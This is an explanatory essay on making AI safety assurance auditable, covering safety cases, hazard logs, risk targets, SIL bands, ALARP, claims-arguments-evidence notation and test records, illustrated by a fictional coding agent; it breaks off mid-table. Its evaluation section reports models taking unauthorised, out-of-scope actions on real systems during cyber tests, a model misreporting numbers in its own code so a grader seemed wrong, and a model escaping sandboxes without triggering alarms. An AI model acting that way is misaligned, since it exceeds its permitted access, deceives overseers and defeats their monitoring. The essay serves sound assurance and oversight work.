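# Auditability of AI Safety Assurance: Records, Evidence and Residual Risk

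## What makes a safety procedure auditable

AI companies test their models for dangerous behaviour and, based on the results, tell customers and governments that the models are safe enough to use. Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People outside the company can seldom redo this work, but they can check it if the company has kept the right records. A safety procedure is auditable when its records let a competent external reviewer check each step and the conclusion. The reviewer may come from a regulator, an insurer, an audit firm or a research institute.

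An auditable procedure can still be a bad one. If a developer runs a weak test and records it perfectly, someone else can see from the record that the test was weak.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm, such as a lift's doors opening onto an empty shaft or the car falling. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm to include damage to property and the environment as well as injury to people. By this definition, an AI system that deletes a company's data does harm even if nobody gets hurt.

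A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. A lift, for example, has a lock that holds the landing doors shut when no car is behind them, and a brake that grips the rails if the car moves too fast. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Because locks stick and brakes wear, some risk from a hazard remains once its safeguards are in place, and this is called residual risk.

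Every product carries some residual risk, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They advise against using "safe" as a label because readers take it as a promise of no risk, and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". To call a lift safe is to say that its residual risk is below a level people have agreed to tolerate, so the claim means little unless that level is stated.

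Assurance for the lift comes mainly from periodic examination. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), confirms that the duty to examine equipment covers lifts used at work. According to HSE's *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment*, a competent person should examine people-lifting equipment every six months, unless a special scheme sets another interval, and must write a report. The examiner may work for the lift's owner but should not be the person who maintains it, who would be assessing their own work.

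A periodic check suits a lift because engineers already know how lifts fail. A newer or more complicated system needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for the lift would include the hazards, what each safeguard does about them, references to the tests of each safeguard, and an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable for office workers travelling within the weight limit. The AI field has adopted the idea with little change. *AI safety cases*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, lists the usual contents as the operating context, the hazards, the controls on them and the residual risk.

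### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases grew out of the nuclear industry and spread to other hazardous ones. The UK Ministry of Defence requires them for military equipment. Its guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), gives two practical reasons for keeping written records: written evidence carries more weight in common law than verbal testimony, and staff who remember the details may leave. The guidance also calls for proof that people in key safety roles were competent and that engineers can trace each derived safety requirement to and from its source. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that covers control systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as a lift's door lock, uses the same kind of traceable record.

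Medical devices offer a second model. A standards committee can assess the known hazards of familiar products once for all manufacturers. For other products, the manufacturer has to find and assess the hazards itself, and ISO/IEC name ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, as a basis for doing so. AI developers mostly have to find and assess hazards themselves too. ISO 14971 gives wrong information as an example of a hazard, but wrong information doesn't injure anyone directly, and *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a page by the medical-device consultancy Johner Institute, treats it as one link in a chain of causes. AI models mostly produce information, so a developer has to state where in the chain it places the hazard, or two people will count the same danger differently.

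The test of whether an outsider can follow the record comes from accounting. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Under its standard on auditors' working papers, *AS 1215*, an experienced auditor who took no part in the audit must be able to learn from the file what the team did, what evidence it gathered, what it concluded, who did and reviewed the work, and when. This requirement was in the first version of the standard (Federal Register, 2004) and remains in the amended text that takes effect on 15 December 2026.

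The PCAOB adapted the test from government auditing, where, it explained at the time, federal auditors had long reviewed audits in which they took no part. Its draft would also have presumed that any unrecorded work had not been done. The board dropped that presumption after commenters objected that it might affect court cases, but kept the substance. If something is missing from the file, the auditor must produce other persuasive evidence, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. The auditor must also keep significant information that contradicts the final conclusion, so a file that holds only the favourable results fails the standard.

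### The outsider's questions

A safety procedure passes the accountants' test if an outsider can answer six questions from its records. The table compares these questions with the contents that *The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998* prescribe for the report British law requires after a lift examination, and with their counterparts in a test of an AI model.

| Question | Lift examination report | Record of an AI safety test |
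|---|---|---|
| What was done? | Type of examination, date, particulars of any test | Test procedure, date, full set of prompts or tasks |
| By whom? | Examiner's name, address, qualifications and employer | Names and roles of testers and reviewers |
| On which version? | Particulars identifying the lift; safe working load in its last examined configuration | Model version, with its settings, tools and filters |
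| Against which criterion, fixed beforehand? | No entry | Pass mark and scoring rules, with proof of their date |
| With what result? | Defects that are, or could become, a danger to people | Scores and transcripts, unfavourable ones included |
| Why does the conclusion follow? | A statement that the lift would be safe to operate, resting on the examiner's judgement | Written argument from the result to the claim |

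The gap in the fourth row does little harm to lift safety. HSE notes that examiners of common equipment follow industry-standard procedures and criteria, so a reader can look them up. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, finds no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most capable systems. An AI developer therefore has to write its own criterion into the record and show that it did so before the results came in. The paper recommends that auditors register their questions, measures and success criteria in advance, as scientists do, so that nobody can fit the standard to the outcome.

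The version audited also matters more for AI than for lifts. An office lift changes little between January and June, but developers keep adjusting a model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Records most often leave the sixth question unanswered. Test results need interpretation. In lecture slides on safety cases, the safety engineer Tim Kelly (2011) asked for the assumptions and implicit judgements in evidence to be presented openly and argued for. One accepted way to do this is to set out claims, arguments and evidence in a fixed notation.

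### A vague claim and a checkable one

"We tested the model and found it safe" answers none of the six questions. Real announcements have been nearly as vague. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of AI tests, examined what Google published about its Gemini Flash 2.0 model. The release blog described a review by the company's Responsibility and Safety Committee, but it gave no concrete safety findings, no detailed account of the adversarial testing and no list of the benchmarks behind the review. Readers therefore could not check anything about the review.

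An outsider can audit a safety score only with details of how it was produced. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, gives the typical example of a model that refuses 94% of the harmful prompts on HarmBench, a public test set. To evaluate that claim, an outsider needs the prompts, the rules for judging an answer, the scoring rubric and the model's version. Developers typically withhold the prompts, omit the instructions to the raters and do not explain the threshold.

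This example of a checkable safety test uses invented figures. On 2 March, a developer finalized a list of 500 harmful prompts, a scoring guide and a pass mark of 475 refusals. On 9 March, two named testers ran the prompts on version 3.2 of the model, with the same filters as the public product. The model refused 470 prompts, five short of the pass mark, and the developer kept all 500 transcripts on file.

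The result is again 94%, and the model failed. If the developer had picked the pass mark afterwards, it could have chosen 450 and announced a success. Even a pass against a mark set beforehand would support only the conclusion that this version refuses prompts of this kind at about this rate. To conclude that the model is "safe enough", the developer must also argue that the list resembles what hostile users will send, and that the remaining failures do tolerable damage. An outsider can dispute that argument because it makes specific claims, which the vague version does not.

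### Transparency, reproducibility and explainability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, which writers often confuse with it.

Transparency means making information available, usually by publishing it. Google's blog post was public but contained almost nothing a reviewer could use, whereas a confidential file can be fully auditable if the reviewer may read it. Brundage and colleagues think publication alone can never be enough for the leading AI companies, because many of the relevant details are rightly secret and require expertise to interpret. They want reviewers to have deep but secure access to non-public material.

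Reproducibility means getting the same result again. It is valuable, and a good record makes it easier, but a test can be auditable without it. Some overload tests damage the lifting equipment, as HSE points out, so nobody would repeat one just to check a report. An AI model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run, or its developer may have withdrawn it, but the original transcripts still show what happened. Nor does reproducibility make a test auditable. Anyone might rerun a public benchmark and get 94% without learning who decided that 94% was enough.

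Explainability concerns whether people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Verma and colleagues write that a system can be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable", but they also list the opacity of large models among the main obstacles to auditing. These positions are compatible because opacity affects only part of what an auditor checks. An auditor can establish who tested which version against what pass mark without understanding the model's inner workings. But if nobody knows why the model refused 470 prompts, those refusals are weaker evidence of how it will respond to the millions it will receive in use.

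### Products, procedures and agent logs

An inspector can audit a lift as a product by riding it and testing the door locks, or audit the procedure for maintaining it by reading the maintenance firm's files to check whether the examinations took place and whether the examiners were qualified. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work on AI that makes the same distinction between audits of a system's properties and audits of the provider's governance and quality management.

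Good process and good outcomes do not always occur together. A lift can be sound without any paperwork, or have a fraying cable even though its owner keeps excellent files. Kim and colleagues examine both process and outcomes because each gives an incomplete signal, but they do not try to establish that good process causes good outcomes. AI companies' internal use of models is a further reason to examine process. A company may use a model internally long before any customer sees it, so an audit confined to released products would miss some of the risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions.

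People who build AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line, use "auditability" in another sense. They mean that an authorised person can reconstruct what an agent did from a protected log of its inputs, commands and results. Such a log is good evidence after an accident such as an agent deleting a database, because investigators can find out which command did it and when. But the log does not record who tested the agent before release, what standard it had to meet, or why somebody gave it access to the database. A company can therefore log everything its agents do without having an auditable safety procedure.

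### Three definitions compared

Verma and colleagues define auditability most broadly, as the capacity of an AI system, together with the processes for developing, testing, deploying and maintaining it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. They include what other scholars call "reviewability", which centres on documentation and access to system logs.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit, rather than auditability, as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. It may involve verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. They come closest to defining auditability when they say that an auditor's own procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning should be on record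 so that a second auditor could repeat the approach and verify the results.

Kim and colleagues prefer the word "assurance" and use "audit" more narrowly. In their usage, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and is punitive in spirit. Assurance also covers the processes behind the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement, with the audit as one large part of it. By that standard, much of what Brundage and colleagues call auditing is assurance, since it includes governance records, staff interviews and continuous monitoring. Kim and colleagues trace their distinction to business accounting, but accountants do not observe it strictly. PCAOB rules cover audits of a company's internal controls over financial reporting, which are a process.

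The disagreement over terms has little effect on what a developer must keep, because all three papers call for evidence and for standards to judge it by. Defining auditability by a procedure's records is narrower than Verma and colleagues' definition, but it has the practical advantage that anyone can test it. The test is to give the records to a qualified person who was not involved and see how many of the six questions they can answer without help from the people who did the work.

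## Defining the system, its hazards and the required reduction in risk

To judge a test result, a reviewer has to know which system the developer tested, which harm the test concerned and how much of that harm the developer will tolerate. Safety engineers settle these matters before testing begins by writing a system definition, a description of the setting, a hazard log, a criticality classification, a set of risk targets, and a plan that matches each safety requirement to a test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these documents and what a reviewer loses when a developer leaves them out.

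### An AI coding agent with access to live data

A fictional company runs an AI coding agent that writes and changes software for its customers. The agent does 2,000,000 tasks a year. In 1 task out of 10,000, it attempts an action that would destroy production data, meaning the live data a customer's business depends on, such as orders or patient records. That makes 200 attempts a year. The agent can do this without hostile intent, for example by mistaking the live database for a test copy or by deleting a table it plans to rebuild.

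The company has three safeguards. A permission check compares each command with a list of what the agent may change during that task. An automated reviewer, a second AI model, reads the commands that pass and blocks any that look destructive. Remaining commands that would affect production run only if a human engineer approves them. A customer loses data only if an attempt gets past all three safeguards. The company has decided to tolerate 0.4 such losses a year, or one every two and a half years.

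### The system and its setting

The system definition lists the language model and everything else that affects what the agent does. Barrett and colleagues found no such definition in the safety case they reviewed, so they drew up their own with eleven components. These included the people who assign and review tasks, the software that assembles the model's prompts, its memory, its tools, the access controls, the monitors and the procedure for handling incidents.

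For the coding agent, the definition would include the model version, the commands and passwords available to the agent, and the exact configuration of the three safeguards. Without these details, a reviewer cannot check that the company tested the system its customers use. A test of the language model alone would not cover the permission check. It could also underestimate the agent's abilities, because tools and memory let a model do things it cannot do by answering a single prompt.

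The description of the setting covers who uses the system, for which tasks, with what permissions and under whose supervision. It also gives the period it applies to. It includes the figure of 2,000,000 tasks, because five times as many would mean 1,000 attempts a year instead of 200, and any arrangement that lets a hurried engineer skip the approval step.

Without a written definition of the system, a reviewer cannot check how many people a failure could affect or whether the supervision assumed in the safety case takes place. Barrett and colleagues had this problem with the phrase "internal deployment", which could have meant use within one AI laboratory or throughout Google, a company of about 185,000 employees.

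### The hazard log and the criticality classification

The hazard log lists each hazard with its causes, consequences, severity, safeguards and status, and is kept up to date. The first two entries in the coding agent's log might read as follows.

- **H1:** The agent runs a command that destroys production data. Possible causes are confusion between live and test databases, an ambiguous instruction, or permissions broader than the task needs. The customer may be unable to trade. The safeguards are the permission check, the automated reviewer and human approval.
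- **H2:** The agent changes how a service routes its traffic. The change passes the automated tests and an engineer approves it, but the service collapses under ordinary load.

H2 is adapted from a scenario by Barrett and colleagues, who point out that it requires no ability beyond writing code. They expect people to contribute to such accidents, for example by turning off confirmation prompts to save time or using production passwords in a test environment. A log that listed only model faults would omit these causes.

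Without a hazard log, a reviewer cannot tell whether the developer considered and dismissed a hazard or never thought of it. A few paragraphs about threats do not solve this, because they give no reason to believe that they cover every hazard. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to write their own account of how harm could occur before comparing it with the developer's, so that the developer's list does not limit what they look for.

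The criticality classification determines how rigorous the rest of the work must be. It usually depends on the severity of the harm, the exposure of people or systems to it, and controllability, the chance of stopping the harm once it has begun. Carmakers use these three factors to rate each hazard from A to D, with D the most demanding. Controllability can be low for software because it acts so fast. In 2012, a faulty code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

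The coding agent has high exposure, since it does millions of tasks, and low controllability, since a deletion can finish before anyone reacts. The severity of a deletion depends on whether the customer has working backups. A reviewer who lacks this classification cannot judge whether the developer has tested enough, because a tool that sorts holiday photographs needs far less evidence than one with access to patient records. According to Barrett and colleagues, a high classification in the car or aviation industry would require formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, several independent kinds of evidence and an independent assessment.

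### Calculating the required risk reduction

A risk target is the highest level of a risk that somebody has declared tolerable in advance. From the target, the developer can calculate how much its safeguards must achieve:

**required risk reduction = frequency of the harmful event without safeguards ÷ tolerable frequency**

For the coding agent this is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. The safeguards together may let through no more than 1 attempt in 500.

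Without a target, a reviewer can check how well the safeguards work but not whether they work well enough. Here, safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would still let through two a year, which is five times the tolerable number.

The figure of 200 depends on the assumption that every attempt would succeed if nothing stopped it, and on a rate of 1 attempt per 10,000 tasks, which may change with the next version of the model. If the rate rose to 1 in 2,000, there would be 1,000 attempts a year and the required reduction would rise to 2,500. The company therefore has to record how it measured the rate, and on which version.

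The 0.4 is a different kind of number because it is a decision, and the record should show who made it, when and why. The reason might be that human engineers doing the same work destroy data about as often. A reviewer could then dispute the comparison or the figures behind it.

### The levels of IEC 61508

Functional-safety engineers sort required risk reductions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The levels come from IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The 2010 edition is still current, and the next is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The fifth part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes both numerical and qualitative methods for choosing a level, and the right one depends on the industry.

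The numerical bands in the table come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) and a glossary by the software company itemis. The second and third columns apply to a safety function that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and the last column applies to one in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Average probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
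|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure. A factor of 500 corresponds to a probability of 0.002, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

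Advertising the coding agent as "SIL 2" would still be wrong. As itemis explains, a SIL applies to a single safety function, not to a whole system. The agent also calls on its safeguards 200 times a year, which is too often to count as rare, so the hourly scale applies. On that scale, 0.4 losses a year is about 0.00005 an hour, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. The standard's calculations were also designed for hardware that breaks and stays broken until someone finds the fault, whereas an AI reviewer can misjudge one command and judge the next correctly. For AI, the levels therefore give only a rough sense of scale.

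SIL bands are also too broad to serve as a pass mark. The 61508 Association gives the example of a pressure-protection system that closes valves when pipe pressure gets too high. The first calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777. A larger allowance for parts that fail together lowers it to 717, and allowing for faults that periodic tests miss lowers it further to 295. All three results are in the SIL 2 band, but 295 would fail a requirement of 500. A reviewer therefore needs the factor itself and the assumptions behind it.

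### As low as reasonably practicable

A system that meets its risk target may still need further risk reduction. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe the usual division of risk into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP, in British usage).

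The principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British workplace safety law. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would plainly be justified.

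ALARP can require a company to adopt a safeguard that costs more than the benefit it brings. Suppose that each loss of production data costs a customer £1 million, and that a fourth safeguard would reduce losses from 0.4 to 0.2 a year. The safeguard would bring a benefit of £200,000 a year. If it costs £250,000 a year, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify it. Under ALARP the company must adopt it unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, which would be hard to argue when the cost exceeds the benefit by only a quarter. HSE gives no formula for gross disproportion, but the larger the original risk, the further the cost can exceed the benefit before HSE considers it grossly disproportionate.

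Inspectors usually compare a workplace with recognised good practice instead of doing such arithmetic. For new technologies, which include most AI agents, HSE expects people to follow good practice as far as it applies and then compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it further. HSE does not treat a strict standard as compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it, so one AI company's unusually costly safeguard would not automatically bind the others.

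An AI developer that borrows the principle has to record the safeguards it considered and rejected, with their estimated costs and benefits, as well as those it adopted. Otherwise a reviewer can confirm that the risk meets the target but cannot tell whether a cheap improvement was available.

### Capability thresholds and verbal ratings

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually start from what a model can do instead of how often harm may occur. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of such companies, describes a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. That judgment depends on factors such as how people will use the model and the wider risk landscape.

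OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject that recommendation. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework on legal requirements in May, it confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

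Capability thresholds can be fairly specific. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes the first model the company placed at the Critical level, for its cybersecurity skills. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An outside expert with enough access could test whether a model meets that description.

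The judgement about residual risk is harder to check. For the coding agent, a capability threshold might be the ability to delete a production database. The agent has that ability, so the company would have to minimise the risk sufficiently. But a reviewer could not tell from that wording whether it would be sufficient to reduce losses to two a year, to 0.4 or to zero. The reviewer could establish that the right committee met and read the right reports, but would have no level of risk against which to check the committee's conclusion.

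### Whether AI developers should set numerical targets

The main argument for a numerical risk target is that the rest of the work depends on it. Barrett and colleagues write that without a risk target, safety requirements have no quantitative basis, and nobody can determine what quality of evidence would be enough. Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 500 takes about ten times as many trials as demonstrating one below 1 in 50, so a developer with no target cannot know how much testing to do. A number is also easier to criticize than a phrase like "sufficiently minimized", because customers can judge whether one lost database every two and a half years is too many.

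The case against is that AI systems' behaviour is hard to predict. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications and known ways of failing. Developers of AI models discover many of the models' abilities only after training. Behaviour varies with the wording of a prompt, and a company that builds on another firm's model may find that the supplier has changed it. A rate measured in March may therefore be wrong by June. OpenAI, describing its own plans in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

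The gravest dangers may have no measurable rate. There is no series of past events from which to estimate how often AI models help terrorists make biological weapons, and attackers, unlike worn valves, adapt to safeguards. A developer who divides one guess by another gets a precise-looking number that is no more reliable than the guesses. Stanley and colleagues' title suggests that industries with far better data also have trouble.

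Barrett and colleagues ask developers for numerical targets but gave no numbers when they assessed the strength of Google DeepMind's evidence. They explained that the estimates would have been highly subjective, that the pieces of evidence overlapped, and that the main dispute was over whether the tests resembled real use. These positions are consistent because people can decide without any data how much risk they will tolerate, but they have to estimate the strength of evidence, and sometimes nobody can do that well.

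The objections therefore apply more to claims that a target has been met than to setting one. Numbers suit harms that are frequent enough to count, such as the coding agent's 200 attempts a year. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a verbal rating may be the best a developer can honestly give. The developer can still record in advance which observations would change the rating, and a reviewer can later check whether any occurred.

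### Laying out claims, arguments and evidence

A reviewer also needs to see how the developer reasons from these documents to the conclusion that the system is safe enough. In the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, a claim is a statement about a particular thing that is either true or false. Evidence is a trustworthy item, such as a set of test results, that establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports the claim above it. A CAE diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

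Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has the same structure but calls a claim a goal, an argument a strategy and an item of evidence a solution. A reviewer who knows one notation can read the other without much trouble. The coding agent's case for hazard H1 would contain the following claims.

- **C1, the main claim:** In the setting described, the agent destroys production data no more than 0.4 times a year on average.
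- **C2:** The agent attempts to do so no more than 200 times a year.
- **C3:** No more than 1 attempt in 500 gets past the three safeguards.
- **C4:** The agent has no route to production data that avoids the safeguards.

The argument that joins them is a calculation, 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4.

C4 would be easy to forget. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter form of CAE intended to catch such omissions. They want each step to be deductive, meaning that the main claim must be true if the smaller claims are. C2 and C3 alone do not guarantee C1, because an agent that found a forgotten password could reach the database by another path. C4, which closes this gap, is what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side claim. They accept that engineers cannot close every gap early in a project, and suggest marking each open one with a side claim that something is missing, with no evidence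 beneath it.

They also limit the kinds of step that an argument may contain to five, which they call blocks:

- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, as when "safe enough" becomes "no more than 0.4 losses a year".
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example one for each safeguard.
- Substitution transfers a claim from one thing to an equivalent thing, such as from the tested version of the agent to the released one.
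- Calculation derives one figure from others.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim to a test result or another record.

A reviewer can ask a standard question about each kind of argument step, such as whether the two things in a substitution are equivalent. Once a piece of reasoning has survived review, engineers can also reuse it in other assurance cases. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes these reusable templates, which Assurance 2.0 calls theories.

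For evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the result would be if the claim were false. One measure that they describe compares the probability of the evidence when the claim is true, P(e | c), with its probability when the claim is false, P(e | ¬c):

**weight of evidence = [P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]**

Suppose the company tests its automated reviewer with obvious deletion commands. A good reviewer would pass 95% of the time, but a poor one would pass 80% of the time, so a pass has a weight of only about 0.09. With disguised commands, a good reviewer might pass 90% of the time and a poor one 10%, which gives a weight of 0.8. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby do not advise putting numbers into the formula and think words such as "low" and "high" are enough. The benefit is having to consider what else could explain the result.

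A defeater is a specific doubt that would weaken or overturn a claim if it were true. Some defeaters show that the evidence is inadequate, for example because the company tested an older version of the agent. Others contradict the claim directly, such as an incident report showing that the agent deleted a customer's records through an unguarded route. Once someone raises a defeater, the developer has to refute it or change the system or the argument. Until the developer does so, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the affected claim and every claim above it as unsupported. A single open doubt about C4 therefore leaves C1 unsupported, however well the three safeguards perform in tests.

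### Matching each requirement to a test

The last document to prepare is the plan that matches each safety requirement to a test, with a pass mark and the statistical confidence required. Without it, a reviewer can read every test report and not notice that one requirement has no test. The table gives the core of such a plan for H1. It also provides traceability, since a reader can trace the link between a claim and its supporting tests in either direction.

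| Requirement | Planned test | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| R1. The agent attempts to destroy production data in at most 1 of 10,000 tasks | Count the attempts in the task logs | C2 |
| R2. The permission check blocks destructive commands that the task does not allow | Replay destructive commands from past incidents | C3 |
| R3. The automated reviewer blocks destructive commands that pass the permission check | Mix disguised destructive commands with harmless ones | C3 |
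| R4. Engineers refuse destructive commands that reach them | Add staged requests to their ordinary approval work | C3 |
| R5. At most 1 attempt in 500 passes all three safeguards | Send staged attempts through the complete system | C3 |
| R6. Every route to production data passes through the safeguards | Have security specialists search for other routes and stray passwords | C4 |

R5 does not follow from R2, R3 and R4, because safeguards that work well separately may fail on the same commands. Any calculation of their combined effect should account for this, and the company therefore needs to test the complete system as well as its parts.

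The target determines the size of that test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 attempt in 500 gets through, the company needs about 1,500 independent attempts without a failure. The agent makes only 200 real attempts a year, so waiting for them would take seven and a half years. The company has to stage the attempts instead, and it needs evidence that they resemble real ones. If it discovers how many attempts it needs only after testing 300 commands, it may be tempted to relax the target. A dated plan would let a reviewer see that it had done so.

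## Recording tests so that an outsider can repeat them

A test plan sets what a developer will measure. The record of each test must include enough detail for an outsider to run it again and judge what the result means. In AI development, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and its score can depend heavily on details that a summary leaves out.

OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory protocols, the same score as an earlier model, o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which wrote the test, recommends the harder task of picking every correct answer, and under that rule o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version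 may no longer have separated good models from better ones.

### What the record must hold

The record starts with the exact model version and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a model receives before any task. It also needs to describe the model's tools, the software around the model and the safeguards that were running.

An incident in July 2026 shows why a test record needs more than the task and the model's name. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took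 actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Nobody could reproduce those effects offline, and a reader who knew only the task and the model's name could not tell whether a version with safeguards would do the same.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn about developers who publish only results obtained with safeguards on. Their models may be more dangerous than the scores suggest once somebody gets round the safeguards.

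Sampling settings control how much chance affects a model's choice of each word. The number of attempts matters even more, because a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and a developer could honestly report either figure. The record should also describe elicitation, which is how testers tried to draw out the capability, including the prompts they used and any extra training they gave the model. Without this description, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard.

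The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model, and its errors can outnumber the real cases of a rare behaviour. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs, and the grader catches every case but also flags 2% of the honest runs. The measured rate will be about 3%, and two-thirds of the flagged runs will be honest. Checking a grader takes care. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (LessWrong, 2026), peralice describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The model's explanations made the grader seem wrong, but a closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

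A human baseline helps readers interpret a test score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so the record has to describe the baseline as well as give its score. Lee and colleagues observe that when a task has no settled right answer, developers often compare an AI system with an existing human or automated system that nobody has formally certified.

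The record must date the pass mark, to show that the developer did not choose it after seeing the scores, and list excluded runs with the reason for each. For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI tested whether models could get out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the total, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The model therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). Readers need the 45% figure to judge how well the sandbox holds and the 16% figure to judge how often this model escapes.

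Finally, the record needs complete transcripts, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling files for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, the company found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If it had kept only scores, the fourth incident would probably not have been found.

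### A completed record for the coding agent

The table records a test of requirement R2, that the coding agent's permission check blocks destructive commands that the task does not allow. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supports claim C3, that at most 1 attempt in 500 gets past the three safeguards |
| Date and people | 8 June 2026; two named testers and a named reviewer |
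| Version | Permission check 4.1, with the rules in force on 1 June |
| System prompt and sampling settings | None: the check is a fixed program and contains no language model |
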